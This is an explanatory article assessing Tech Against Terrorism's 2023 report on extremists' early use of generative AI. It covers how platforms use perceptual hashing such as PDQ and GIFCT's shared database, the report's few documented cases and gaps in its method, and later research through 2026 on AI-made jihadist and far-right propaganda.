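# Tech Against Terrorism's 2023 report on extremists' early use of generative AI

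## Who is Tech Against Terrorism, and how do platforms find known terrorist content?

In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, a small non-profit organisation in London, published an eight-page briefing, "Early terrorist experimentation with generative artificial intelligence services". Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions. The organisation had archived more than 5,000 items that terrorists and violent extremists had made with such software. It warned that these tools could one day defeat the fingerprint matching that online platforms use to recognise known propaganda, though it saw little evidence of systematic use and rated the immediate risk of wide adoption as low. Knowing who did the counting and how the matching works helps in judging the count and the warning.

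### The organisation

Adam Hadley founded Tech Against Terrorism in 2016, more or less by accident. Hadley was writing a master's dissertation at King's College London on *Dabiq*, the Islamic State's magazine, using simple language-processing software to study how jihadists draw selectively on Islamic scripture. An official working at the UN Security Council noticed the dissertation, and Hadley joined a small Swiss-government-funded research project on terrorists' use of the internet. The project grew into Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative of the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate. Hadley gave this account in *A View from the CT Foxhole* (Rassler, 2025), an interview for the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

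The UN still supports the organisation, but a separate body, the Online Harms Foundation, runs it. Tech Against Terrorism names six governments that have funded it (Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom) and aims to raise an equal amount from the technology industry. The industry's share comes from services the organisation sells to companies and from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Microsoft has also worked directly with the organisation to pilot an AI detection tool. GIFCT (2022) said its payments funded mentoring for companies that wanted to join the forum. According to Hadley's *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2024*, that arrangement ended in 2024, after the organisation had advised more than 50 platforms. Despite the industry's funding, Hadley accused the major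 technology companies in late 2025 of "a profound moral failure" over terrorist content.

Hadley put the staff at five to ten people in 2025 and wanted neither a bigger team nor more funding. The organisation can stay this small partly because Hadley is also chief executive of QuantSpark, an AI consultancy that also dates from 2016. The two are separate entities, but the non-profit has had an "almost pro bono" pool of technical specialists to draw on, and Hadley says it would not have survived on grants and company money alone. As a result, the organisation understands the technology better than most groups of its size. But Hadley, who commends generative AI at length as a counter-terrorism tool in the CTC interview, also runs a business that sells AI.

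### How the analysts work

The organisation's main tool is the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP), which it launched in November 2020 with support from the Canadian government. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform Transparency Report* for December 2021 to November 2022 describes how it works. Terrorist groups tend to gather on what the analysts call a beacon platform, often a messaging app, where they post links to files on smaller sites. Analysts follow the groups' channels by hand, while automated scrapers copy the posts and extract the links. An analyst then checks each item and records who made it, where it was and whether it is graphic. The TCAP computes a hash of the item (a short digital fingerprint), archives both, and emails the host platform the exact link. The email is advisory, so the platform decides what to do. Software then checks the link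 repeatedly to see whether the item is still there.

In those twelve months, the analysts submitted 18,995 links, and the TCAP sent 10,174 alerts to 57 companies. By the time of the transparency report, 82% of the content in those alerts was offline. Companies took down 84% of the Islamist material and 61% of the far-right material. Sites that archive web pages removed less than half of the content they were alerted to.

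The TCAP accepts only official material from groups and people designated as terrorist by a democratic state or a body such as the UN or the EU, plus a few attackers' manifestos and livestreams that New Zealand's classification office has banned. Analysts leave out anything they cannot attribute to a listed entity, so a poster that an unaffiliated sympathiser makes with an image generator is excluded, however violent it is. States have designated fewer far-right groups than Islamist ones, and 92% of the year's alerts concerned Islamist material. The organisation attributes this gap to differences in how the two camps spread propaganda.

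At the end of 2024, the archive held more than 46,000 files and the organisation's list held more than 182,000 hashes. An undated Tech Against Terrorism page, evidently later, gives 53,990 files and 213,512 hashes.

Numbers like these reflect the analysts' effort at least as much as the terrorists' output. In autumn 2025, the team tested whether there was an upper limit to what it could find in a month. It reported 10,000 links in 30 days, more than half its total for all of 2021–22, using keyword searches that it called elementary. Tech Against Terrorism's *Beyond 10,000 URLs* concluded that there was no limit, and 26.3% of the links still worked when the organisation wrote up the exercise. The same team collected the 5,000 AI-made items, so that count should not be read as an estimate of how much exists either.

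### Exact and perceptual hashes

An alert deals with one link, while hashes let a platform catch further copies of a file, even at the moment of upload. After someone identifies a file as terrorist content, software adds its hash to a list. When a user uploads a file, the platform computes its hash in the same way and checks the list for it.

The simplest kind of hash is an exact (or cryptographic) hash. *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, by Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells, explains that changing the colour of a single pixel produces a completely different value. Any edit to the picture therefore prevents a match. The paper gives the example of the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman livestreamed. In the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed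 another 300,000 that got through. More than 800 visibly different versions circulated, and some users edited the video on purpose to avoid detection.

Platforms mostly rely instead on perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the image does. A well-documented one is PDQ, which Facebook released as open-source software in August 2019 (Davis and Rosen, 2019, *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*). Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) outline how it works in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*. The software first shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring areas. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and keeps a 16-by-16 grid of the results. Each of the 256 numbers in the grid becomes a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 otherwise. The resulting 256 bits are the image's fingerprint.

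To compare two fingerprints, the software counts the positions in which they differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. The strings 1011 and 1001 differ in one position, so their distance is 1. PDQ's designers regard a distance of 30 or less as a confident match. (Their documentation, as a page on pkg.go.dev quotes it, puts the cut-off at 31.)

Suppose a platform holds the fingerprint of a known propaganda poster, and a user uploads a heavily compressed copy. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, tested this kind of compression on 250,000 photographs, reducing each to 30% quality. The median distance between original and copy was 0.0078 of the fingerprint's length, or 2 of its 256 bits. That is far below the threshold of 30, so the software would report a match.

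If another user uploads a holiday photograph, about half the bits in its hash will agree with the poster's by chance, so there is no match. Over some 50 million pairs of different images, the mean distance was 0.5, or 128 of 256 bits. The standard deviation was about 8 bits, which puts the cut-off roughly twelve standard deviations below the mean for unrelated images. However, the closest pair in the sample was only 10 bits apart, so an occasional false match is possible.

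The method copes much less well with some other edits that take seconds to make. These are the median distances that McKeown and Buchanan measured for PDQ, converted into bits:

| Change to the image | Median distance, out of 256 | Match at 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 30% quality | 2 | Yes |
| Enlarged to 150% | 6 | Yes |
| Reduced to a thumbnail | 18 | Yes |
| Small watermark in a corner | 24 | Yes |
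| 5% cropped from every side | 84 | No |
| Black border added | 102 | No |
| Mirrored | 128 | No |

PDQ does not match a mirrored poster to the original. Dalins and colleagues had found much the same with 225,887 images from Australian police investigations into child abuse. Of the copies saved in a new file format, 99.96% fell within the cut-off for a match, but cropping away even less than 5% of an image pushed it outside, and a large opaque watermark prevented slightly more than half of the matches. They concluded that PDQ is robust for images that people have altered "non-adversarially", a word they took from its designers. Platforms can compute extra hashes for transformed versions of each picture, but this slows searches and produces more false matches.

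### Sharing hashes between platforms

A company that identifies a new execution video can spare other companies the same work by sharing the video's hash. GIFCT's database is the largest such arrangement for terrorist content that publishes its figures. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, a member identifies an item, computes its hash and adds the hash to the database with a label, provided that the item meets common criteria. Members share no user data. A second member checks new uploads against the database, sends any match to a human reviewer and applies its own rules, so adding a hash does not automatically remove content from other platforms.

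At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, roughly 123,500 more than in the previous year's account. These represented about 329,000 distinct images, 79,000 distinct videos and 200 texts. There are more hashes than items partly because a company may hash the same item with several algorithms, as Davis and Rosen say Facebook does. GIFCT then had 39 members. X, which had co-founded it as Twitter, had left during the year, and seven companies had joined, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic. GIFCT (2026) counted 44 members in November 2026. Not all members use the database. The annual report lists 23 companies and services that had connected to it or were doing so.

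GIFCT first accepted images and videos from groups on a single UN sanctions list. It later added footage by attackers, then manifestos and branded propaganda, and it now also accepts content by type, such as the glorification of terrorist acts. GIFCT might therefore accept the homemade poster that the TCAP excludes.

GIFCT maintains that nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash. Macdonald and colleagues are less sure, because a perceptual hash has to reveal something about the image to work, and they describe attacks that use the hash to regenerate the original. They also describe a form of sabotage in which someone creates an image with the same hash as a harmless one, such as a corporate logo, and gets it onto the list so that the platform blocks the logo.

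Small platforms have the most to gain from using hashes shared by others. Between November 2020 and January 2023, Tech Against Terrorism found terrorist content on 187 platforms, 78 of them small or very small, although its search deliberately favoured such sites. Companies of that size rarely have the staff, languages or specialist knowledge to recognise propaganda, and a file remains available as long as one of them keeps it online. Looking up a hash is quick and cheap, but GIFCT asks its members for regular transparency reports and a public commitment to human rights, among other things, which is demanding for a site with few employees. Macdonald and colleagues advise platforms that cannot join to look for other partners. One alternative is Tech Against Terrorism's own hash list, which has less than a tenth as many hashes as GIFCT's.

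Matching finds only content that someone has already identified, however widely platforms share their records of it. A new terrorist video passes every check until a person or another tool recognises it.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to categorise content. It can flag material that nobody has seen before, but it makes mistakes with irony, dialect, context and new slang, so platforms mostly use classifiers to select items for human review.

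### Generative AI tools in mid-2023

By the middle of 2023, anyone with a web browser could produce new material in minutes. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released to the public in November 2022, could write, summarise and translate text in many languages. Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 made pictures from written descriptions. ElevenLabs' software could generate speech that imitated a particular voice from a short recording. Video tools were less advanced. Runway's Gen-2 made clips that were a few seconds long and had obvious flaws.

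The companies behind these services ran them on their own servers, so they could refuse a request or close an account. Companies had no such control over models that people could download. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion for download in August 2022, and Meta did the same with the language model Llama 2 in July 2023. A user with a suitable computer could run either one privately, without any company seeing their requests.

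## What did the November 2023 report find?

Tech Against Terrorism had archived 5,000 AI-made items, which its analysts described as a small fraction of the material they identify in a year. They called extremists' use of generative AI experimental, with "little evidence" of systematic use. They rated the immediate risk as low but expected a threat to emerge in the medium to long term.

Readers cannot examine the 5,000 items. The report presents only a handful of cases as evidence, all from June to October 2023.

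### The cases

Two of the cases come from the far right. One is a messaging channel, first active on 2 July 2023, that shared racist, antisemitic and pro-Nazi images. The analysts counted 360 messages in it, though the number of separate images could be higher or lower. The images allegedly came from a legitimate app in the Google Play Store, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, the web page that announced the report. If so, the channel's owner would have needed a phone but no technical skill.

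The other is a guide to making memes with AI, which the analysts dated to 12 October and which set "good" examples beside "bad" ones. Outsiders have confirmed this case best. A week earlier, 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* had described an organised campaign on 4chan, an anonymous message board, to make such pictures with Microsoft's free image generator. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) described a guide that made the same comparison and had spread across 4chan's politics board and a second site. It also counted 254 posts on that board since 1 October that mentioned the generator's address. Media Matters, an American media watchdog, later found that users had shared a link to the generator hundreds of times, drawing more than 100,000 replies, many of which contained an apparent AI image. If only one in twenty did, this one board produced as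 many generated images as the report's whole archive contains.

The two Islamic State cases involve supporters, and neither concerns images. In mid-August, a group that gives these supporters technical advice published a guide in Arabic on using AI tools without revealing their identity. According to the announcement, the guide was about ChatGPT. It is evidence of interest in the tool and some concern about what an AI company might see, but it does not show that anyone followed the advice or used ChatGPT to make propaganda.

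In the same month, a supporter claimed to have run an Islamic State leadership message through an open-source speech recogniser, a program that turns recorded speech into text. According to Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, a study for the Middle East Institute, the result was text in Arabic, Indonesian and English. The analysts had only the supporter's word for the method, but the claim is plausible because the software was free and this is an ordinary use of it. Bolpagni (2025), in *AI-powered Translation*, documented a similar case from May 2025. Someone used Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech recogniser, to put English subtitles on a reading of an Islamic State editorial. A user posted the video in a chat room with more than 10,800 members, and another member praised the translation the same day.

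Transcription may matter more than the generated images. A generated poster competes with all the other posters, while an Islamic State leader's speech is official propaganda that already has an audience. Translating such a speech used to depend on a few people who knew the right languages.

In the al-Qaeda case, a propaganda outlet that supports the group but isn't part of it made posters with images that the analysts thought "highly likely" to be AI-made. They had recorded four instances since June.

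Finally, the analysts looked at images that circulated after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. Wells notes that these included several posters, made or enhanced with AI, on official channels of the al-Qassam Brigades, Hamas's armed wing. This is the only one of the cases in which a designated group's own media operation appears to have used the technology. It is also the one the analysts played down most firmly, calling the AI material negligible beside the authentic content from the attack. Hamas had little need for invented scenes because it had hours of real footage.

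### How the analysts recognised AI images

The analysts judged images largely by their mistakes, such as bent rifle barrels, misplaced gun sights and distorted flag designs. The image generators of 2023 made many such errors because they imitated the look of a rifle without any information about how its parts fit together.

Intelligence analysts often fail to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) showed real photographs and photorealistic AI images to 32 analysts working for the US government. With unlimited time and the ability to zoom in, the analysts classified 72% of the images correctly. They recognised 78% of the AI images but only 67% of the real photographs, mistaking the rest for fakes. After half an hour's training on visual flaws, such as malformed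 text and objects that could not work, their overall accuracy rose to about 82%, mostly because they called fewer real photographs fake.

Errors of this size matter most when AI images are rare. Suppose an analyst with the untrained group's error rates checks 1,000 images, of which 100 are AI-made. The analyst correctly flags 78 of the AI-made ones but also wrongly flags about 297 of the 900 real ones, so only about one in five flags is correct.

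Tech Against Terrorism's analysts probably did better than that. A poster with a warped rifle is easier to recognise as AI-made than a photorealistic portrait, and the analysts knew where each image had come from. If a channel advertised its pictures as AI-made, they didn't need to judge by eye. But the report gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell how many of the 5,000 items were identified by eye or how many of those identifications were wrong.

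The method also becomes less reliable as image generators improve. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to distinguish real portraits from ones made with Midjourney's version 7. They were right 54% of the time overall and 52% of the time on the AI images, little better than chance. The test was harder than an analyst's work because Pavão had hand-picked the most convincing images and participants took about seven seconds on each. But a propagandist can also pick the best of several attempts, and an analyst who relies on flaws will catch only the careless work. If the number of detected images fell from one year to the next, the analyst could not tell whether extremists had lost interest or acquired better software.

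### When the generated part breaks no rule

The analysts also pointed out that a propagandist making such a poster can ask a generator for a harmless image, such as a mountain landscape at dusk, and add the slogan and logo afterwards in ordinary editing software. Neither the request nor the picture breaks any rule. According to Bellingcat, Microsoft's generator could reject a request because of its wording or block the finished image, but neither check covers what the user does with the file later.

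Criezis (2024), in *AI Caliphate*, found that Islamic State supporters similarly combined AI output with hand-drawn art and photo editing. The group's flag appeared in 45% of the images in the study, although the generators did not reliably reproduce it. Criezis could not determine how the makers had added it.

When a poster combines an AI-generated background, such as a sky, with a human-written slogan, the AI company is limited in what it can do, however strict its filters are. The platform where someone uploads the poster is the first company that could recognise it as propaganda. Such posters are also hard to count, because they are only partly "AI-generated".

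### What the figure of 5,000 counts

Tech Against Terrorism has described the 5,000 items inconsistently. The report describes them as *produced by* terrorists and violent extremists, but the announcement describes them as *shared in* terrorist and violent extremist spaces, which would include a picture that a sympathiser copied from an ordinary website. Tech Against Terrorism's later explainer, *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, also uses "shared in" and adds that the first analysis "examined" 5,000 pieces, although the report discusses only a few cases.

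The report and the announcement also compare the 5,000 with different totals. In the report, they are a small fraction of all the material that the organisation identifies in a year, which suggests that AI played a minor part. In the announcement, they are a fraction of "this kind of material available on the internet", which suggests that much more existed. Both can be true, but a journalist who read only the announcement would be more alarmed than one who read the report. The report's comparison is also hard to check. Analysts submitted 18,995 links to the organisation's alert system in 2021–22, and 5,000 would be about a quarter of that, so the analysts must have had a larger yearly total in mind.

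The report does not explain how the analysts chose where to look, give the collection period, or break the 5,000 down by group, platform or medium (text, images, audio or video). *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2023* (Hadley, 2023) states that the team began tracking extremists' use of generative AI that year "for the first time", so the collection cannot go far back. The team also had no earlier figure to compare with, so the 5,000 is not evidence of a rise.

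Two smaller studies show what a breakdown would have added. Criezis collected 286 images from supporters of the Islamic State and listed them by account and platform. One person had made 215 of them. About two dozen people as busy as that would be enough to produce 5,000 items, so the report's total gives little idea of how many extremists were using the tools. (The account totals add up to 285, a slip that a reader can spot only because Criezis published them.)

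In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025), Gaba and De Cristofaro began with 900 images from April to July 2024. Most came from a Twitter account that reposted 4chan material, and the rest from "memetic warfare" threads on 4chan. They used a detection program to score each image for the probability that it was artificial and kept the 100 that scored above 0.85, of which 66 were unique. They do not report how often the program errs, so their figure is uncertain too, but they do document their steps. Fewer than one in thirteen of the collected images ended up in the final count, even though they came from places where users swapped AI pictures.

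Later totals from Tech Against Terrorism have the same gaps. In 2024 the organisation reported in *OpenAI Report Highlights Need to Tackle Disinformation Actors* that it had archived over 20,000 AI-made items. That June, Hadley told WIRED that the team had archived "tens of thousands" of AI-generated images by far-right extremists alone, a remark reproduced in Tech Against Terrorism's *News Mention* (2024). A fourfold rise in well under a year probably reflects some real growth, since the tools had become better and more popular, but a team that had only just started looking would have found more in its second year anyway.

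### Telegram and the dates

The report does not show what share of the 5,000 items came from Telegram, or from messaging apps in general, because it gives no breakdown by platform. One of its headings names Telegram, and Wells describes the far-right images as coming from a Telegram channel, but elsewhere the report refers to messaging apps without naming them. In a 2024 statement, the organisation judged that a much greater quantity of material was "highly likely to be available on messaging apps", but this was an estimate of what the analysts had not collected.

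Where researchers find this material depends heavily on where they search. Criezis started from public Instagram accounts and found AI-made Islamic State propaganda on Instagram, Facebook, Pinterest and the art-sharing site Pixiv. The most productive supporter had 105 images on Pinterest alone. An analyst who mainly follows extremist channels on messaging apps will mostly find it there.

The report's summary and body also give different dates for two items. The privacy guide is dated 17 August in one place and 15 August in another. The neo-Nazi channel is dated both early August and 21 July, presumably when it was discovered, since it had been active since 2 July. Neither discrepancy affects the findings, but they suggest that nobody checked the document very closely before publication.

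### What the cases establish

Despite these gaps, the cases show that by the summer of 2023 supporters of the Islamic State, supporters of al-Qaeda and neo-Nazis were all trying out generative AI or advising others how to use it. That conclusion needs only a few sound examples, so it holds even if many of the 5,000 items were misidentified. Wells also cites supporting evidence from Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, who disclosed in late October 2023 that the bureau had evidence of AI helping to spread terrorist propaganda, including through better translation.

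The claim that the use was *not* systematic is harder to support with cases, because a team can always miss some, but it also has some outside support. Wells calls the report's data set "fairly small" but accepts its description of an experimental phase, and cites an October 2023 study that found no "serious or sustained engagement" with AI as a tool among the British far right. Many of the people studied complained that chatbots were "woke". None of the report's cases shows that AI-made propaganda reached more people, or persuaded them better, than propaganda made without AI.

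### The forecast

The analysts expressed their judgements in intelligence terms such as "likely" and "highly likely". In the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%, "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. British government analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low to show how good the underlying information is. Tech Against Terrorism's report does not define its terms or give a confidence rating.

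On the British scale, the claim that the al-Qaeda outlet's images were "highly likely" AI-made would leave a 10% to 20% chance that they were not. The announcement's main forecast, that the early experiments are "likely to be indicative" of future exploitation, would be much less certain. Much of the rest uses "could", including the analysts' list of six kinds of possible misuse. The British guidance warns against such wording because it sounds like a judgement without making clear what the judgement is. "Medium to long term" is similarly vague, since it gives no date by which a forecast could be proved wrong.

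Some later events fit the forecast. Bolpagni reports that Islamic State Khorasan Province, the group's branch in Afghanistan, used an AI-made news bulletin in May 2024 to claim an attack in Bamiyan, so AI use was no longer limited to experiments by supporters. This case remained an exception. According to a later overview from GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, supporters were behind most Islamic State activity with AI, al-Qaeda examples were isolated, and AI propaganda was more widespread on the violent far right.

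Tech Against Terrorism's assessment has varied. In its 2024 statement, the organisation said that the technology was perhaps still in its infancy but that the threat had been "permanently altered". A year later, in the interview with Rassler, Hadley said "we haven't seen a big shift with AI" and described most terrorist activity online as simple and rudimentary. Hadley was most worried by propaganda tailored to the individual, but put it at 0.01% of activity, which seems to be a figure of speech rather than a measurement. Hadley still expected trouble from AI agents that could run tens of thousands of fake accounts, and thought it was "not so far away".

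## Could generative AI defeat hash matching and multiply propaganda, as the report warned?

Tech Against Terrorism's analysts described six ways extremists might misuse generative AI, all involving making or spreading propaganda. They offered all six as possibilities (every entry in the list on the organisation's explainer page contains the word "could"), and the report documents no case of AI-made variants getting past a hash database. The organisation examined attack planning later, in a benchmark of AI models covered in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026).

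Half of the list starts from material platforms already know. In *media spawning*, a propagandist gives an AI tool one image or video and gets back thousands of altered versions. *Variant recycling* means remaking old propaganda so that it passes as new, and *subverting moderation* means using AI to design versions that get past a platform's checks. The three methods overlap a good deal, and a moderator looking at an altered poster could not tell which had produced it. All three threaten hash matching in the same way.

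*Fully synthetic propaganda* has no original. The analysts' examples were artificial speeches, images and interactive environments. The remaining two categories are *automated translation*, which could put a text into more languages than a platform's moderators can read, and *personalised propaganda*, which could tailor messages to particular groups of potential recruits.

### How much change a hash can absorb

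A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, such as recompression, but several ordinary edits can stop PDQ from matching a copy to the original, so nobody needed AI to get a known picture past a single hash in 2023. AI could make it possible to produce more versions, and ones that look like finished pictures rather than damaged copies.

PDQ records the coarse pattern of light and dark in an image, so if an AI tool redraws a known poster but keeps this pattern, the new version may still match. If the composition changes, the distance between the two hashes grows towards the 128 bits that typically separate unrelated pictures, and the match fails. Better hashing would not help detect a new image, because the list contains no counterpart to match it against.

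Platforms could loosen the cut-off, but false matches would rise steeply. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, cropped copies differed from their originals by a median of 84 bits, with a standard deviation of about 14. A platform would have to raise PDQ's cut-off from 30 to 84 to catch half of them, and to about 100 to catch nearly nine in ten. If the distances between unrelated pictures follow a bell curve, roughly one unrelated pair in 40 million would match at a cut-off of 84, and about one in 4,000 at 100.

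GIFCT's database represents about 329,000 images. With the cut-off at 84, a holiday photograph would have just under a 1% chance of accidentally matching one of them. With the cut-off at 100, it would accidentally match about 80. *MONET* (2026), a project to assemble pictures for training image generators, had the same problem on a small scale. Its 64-bit perceptual hash found true duplicates at strict settings, but at looser ones it began to group unrelated pictures that shared a layout.

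Newer fingerprints, produced by neural networks trained to give a picture and its altered copies similar values, do better. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested 35 fingerprinting methods for images, audio and video. For one comparison, they set the image methods to make at most one false match in ten million pairs. The best method recognised 75.5% of the altered images, and the best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65%.

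So even a very good fingerprint missed a quarter of the altered copies. One false match in ten million also adds up: against a list of 329,000 images, about one harmless upload in thirty would trigger one. (The test may be harsh in this respect. It used product photographs, and most of the false matches came from near-copies within the catalogue.)

Those figures describe altered copies in general. An adversary who studies the hash can do more damage, and Kazempourradi and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers fooled PDQ and similar systems. The analysts were therefore right that someone with skill and motive can defeat a hash, but these attacks all took place in research and don't show what terrorists have done. Defences are also being developed. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents DualShield, a way to strengthen existing neural-network hashes against such attacks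 without retraining them, and evaluates it on eight hashes and three collections of images.

### A thousand versions of one poster

If one supporter made 1,000 versions of each of 100 known posters, all too different to match the original or one another, a platform would need 100,000 new hashes to recognise every version. GIFCT's whole database grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, so one person could in principle create the need for four-fifths of a year's growth.

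Reviewers' time would be a much tighter limit than storage. A PDQ hash takes up 32 bytes, so 100,000 of them would fill 3.2 megabytes, about as much as one phone photo. If a reviewer spent one minute on each version before adding its hash, 100,000 versions would take nearly 1,700 hours, or roughly a working year. The longer list would also produce more false matches. If each comparison had a one-in-ten-million chance of a false match, another 100,000 hashes would wrongly flag one more harmless upload in every hundred.

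A shared hash is useful only if someone uploads the same file again. If every upload were unique, a platform could add all 100,000 hashes without overloading its database and still never match one of them.

So far, people who spread extremist material have mostly copied it without changing it. Facebook's figures for the Christchurch video work out at nearly 1,900 uploads for each visibly different version. Most people who share a video have no wish to remake it first, and hash matching stays useful while that is true. It would become much less useful if apps made remaking a video as easy as forwarding it. That is a likelier route to the analysts' scenario than a lone propagandist with 100,000 posters.

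### Finding propaganda without a known original

Platforms have other tools that do not depend on a known file. A classifier can flag a redrawn poster or an entirely new one. Tech Against Terrorism also proposed studying how well generative AI could recognise terrorist content by its meaning, which would not change if the layout were altered.

An image's meaning can be hard to detect, though. Macdonald and Czerwinsky's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (VOX-Pol, 2026) describes AI-made memes that put far-right killers in silly scenes, such as the Christchurch gunman on a child's pink bicycle, usually with the number of people murdered written across the image. A classifier that looks for weapons, flags or blood would find none. Some of these memes had thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok.

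Another approach is to detect whether AI made an image. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) combines fingerprint matching with such a detector to cover images outside the known database. The EU's AI Act now requires AI companies to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form, and since 2 December 2026 this has included systems that were on the market before August. But most AI images are harmless, so a platform can't conclude that a picture is propaganda just because a detector or a mark shows that AI made it.

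*EditTrack* (2025) addresses the problem of recycled material more directly. The method runs a known image through an AI editor again and uses the traces left by editing to judge whether a suspicious picture came from the same source. It needs the original image, so an organisation that archives the files, as Tech Against Terrorism does, is better placed to use it than one that holds only hashes.

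A video gives a platform more to match than a single image does. vPDQ, one method in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, compares clips by the share of frames that closely match, so altering a few frames won't necessarily prevent a match. Audio can also be fingerprinted, so a remade video that keeps the original narration may still match on sound.

A platform can also close the accounts that post propaganda. Closing the accounts of the most prolific supporter in Criezis's study would have removed three-quarters of the images without hash matching, though the supporter could open new ones. Alerts about links, such as those from the TCAP, also work without hashes because they identify a file by its location. However, an analyst has to find the link first, and that work grows with the amount of propaganda.

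### The forecasts and what happened

The analysts expected further experiments within three to twelve months, or by November 2024. This was a safe forecast, since experiments had already begun, and it proved correct. Islamic State Khorasan Province's AI-made news bulletins, for instance, date from March and May 2024.

Hadley made a bolder prediction in November 2023, telling WIRED that manipulation that could break hashing might arrive in "six months or so", which would have been about May 2024. The closest published case came more than two years later and is ambiguous.

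The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, spent six months following AI-made jihadist content on TikTok. Its *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) describes cartoon remakes of official Islamic State videos and news bulletins. One account posted 25 of them between June and August 2026, and the remakes that ISD reviewed from those months drew more than 137,000 views. They are much like the variant recycling that Tech Against Terrorism's analysts imagined. The remakes appeared to get past moderation, but ISD could not establish why.

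Hash matching may have failed because the cartoons looked too different from the originals. It's also possible that nobody had added the originals to TikTok's hash list, or that a classifier mislabeled the cartoons as ordinary animation. TikTok could find out by comparing the cartoons with its own records.

Or the platform may have been missing a lot of Islamic State material, AI-made or not. Earlier in the year, ISD's *Coordinating through Chaos* (2026) had tracked hundreds of accounts on Facebook, TikTok and Instagram. According to 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026), 350 of the accounts were on Facebook, where one video of a fighter talking to the camera had more than 77,000 views. Some supporters used AI, for instance to make the dead leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi appear to give speeches. But the group's methods of avoiding moderation, such as coded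 language and hijacked channels, had hardly changed. Engagement had nevertheless risen to the highest level ISD's analysts had recorded.

ISD did not settle on a cause for the rise, but its author, Moustafa Ayad, pointed to cuts in the companies' moderation teams. If that is right, Islamic State supporters had little reason to try to defeat hash matching, because much simpler methods were working.

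### How common AI propaganda became

The totals that Tech Against Terrorism gave in 2024 do not help much here. The 20,000 AI-made items and the "tens of thousands" of far-right images are hard to reconcile unless nearly everything in the archive was far-right or the collection was growing very quickly. More importantly, neither figure comes with a count of all the material the analysts saw while collecting, so 20,000 AI-made items could be a large share of extremist propaganda or a tiny one.

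Hadley still saw no big shift in July 2025. In the interview with CTC, he complained that the debate about generative AI was distracting from basics, such as the 400 websites the team believed were run by designated terrorist organisations.

In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) reached a similar view two months later. The Khorasan bulletins had not become routine, and traditional ways of making audio, video and images remained the norm. Wells found little evidence that terrorist material had surged or that AI had made propaganda more effective.

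Wells compared terrorists with organised criminals, who had quickly taken up AI for fraud, fake identity documents and sexual abuse imagery. Terrorists had access to the same tools, many of them free and easy to use, so a lack of money or skill does not explain very well why they were slower to adopt them. Good moderation does not explain it well either, since platforms were struggling with ordinary propaganda and could hardly have been stopping most of the AI-made kind. Wells suggested that many groups were content with the methods they had.

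Wells also cited a figure of about 2% for AI content in posts on X by the British far right. It comes from Sibley and Bowes's *Exploiting the Algorithm*, which examined seven groups and activists, mostly between January and May 2025. The 2% applies only to the three heaviest users. Across all seven, 62 of 4,664 posts (1.3%) contained AI-generated material. The true share could be higher, because most of the AI content was unlabelled and the researchers had to recognise it themselves. The accounts were also public, and several belonged to political organisations, so they may be a poor guide to neo-Nazi channels on messaging apps.

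Futurism's *AI für England* describes a survey of hundreds of racist social media posts that Beatriz Buarque of the London School of Economics and colleagues submitted to the UK parliament. AI-made images were a small part of the total, but they averaged more than three times the views of a typical post. This is in some tension with Wells's finding on impact, although views don't measure persuasion and a few very popular posts can raise an average.

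In 2026, researchers described more extremist use of generative AI. Macdonald and Czerwinsky found AI-made images and video in all four milieus they studied: jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and networks devoted to violence for its own sake. The German organisation Violence Prevention Network also found such images across ideologies in *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026). One Islamist Instagram account, with just over 1,600 followers, posted mainly AI-made animation. A far-right account with 24,000 followers used AI images in many of its posts.

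ISD counted 150 AI-made jihadist videos on TikTok, from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total. Many of the makers were not committed supporters of any group. Some belonged to online fan communities for mass killers, and others wanted mainly to shock. They put attackers into the same kinds of dance and football-crowd videos that other users were making of themselves. In its 2026 terrorism report, which ISD quotes, Europol also describes the boundaries between terrorist ideologies and other violence as increasingly blurred.

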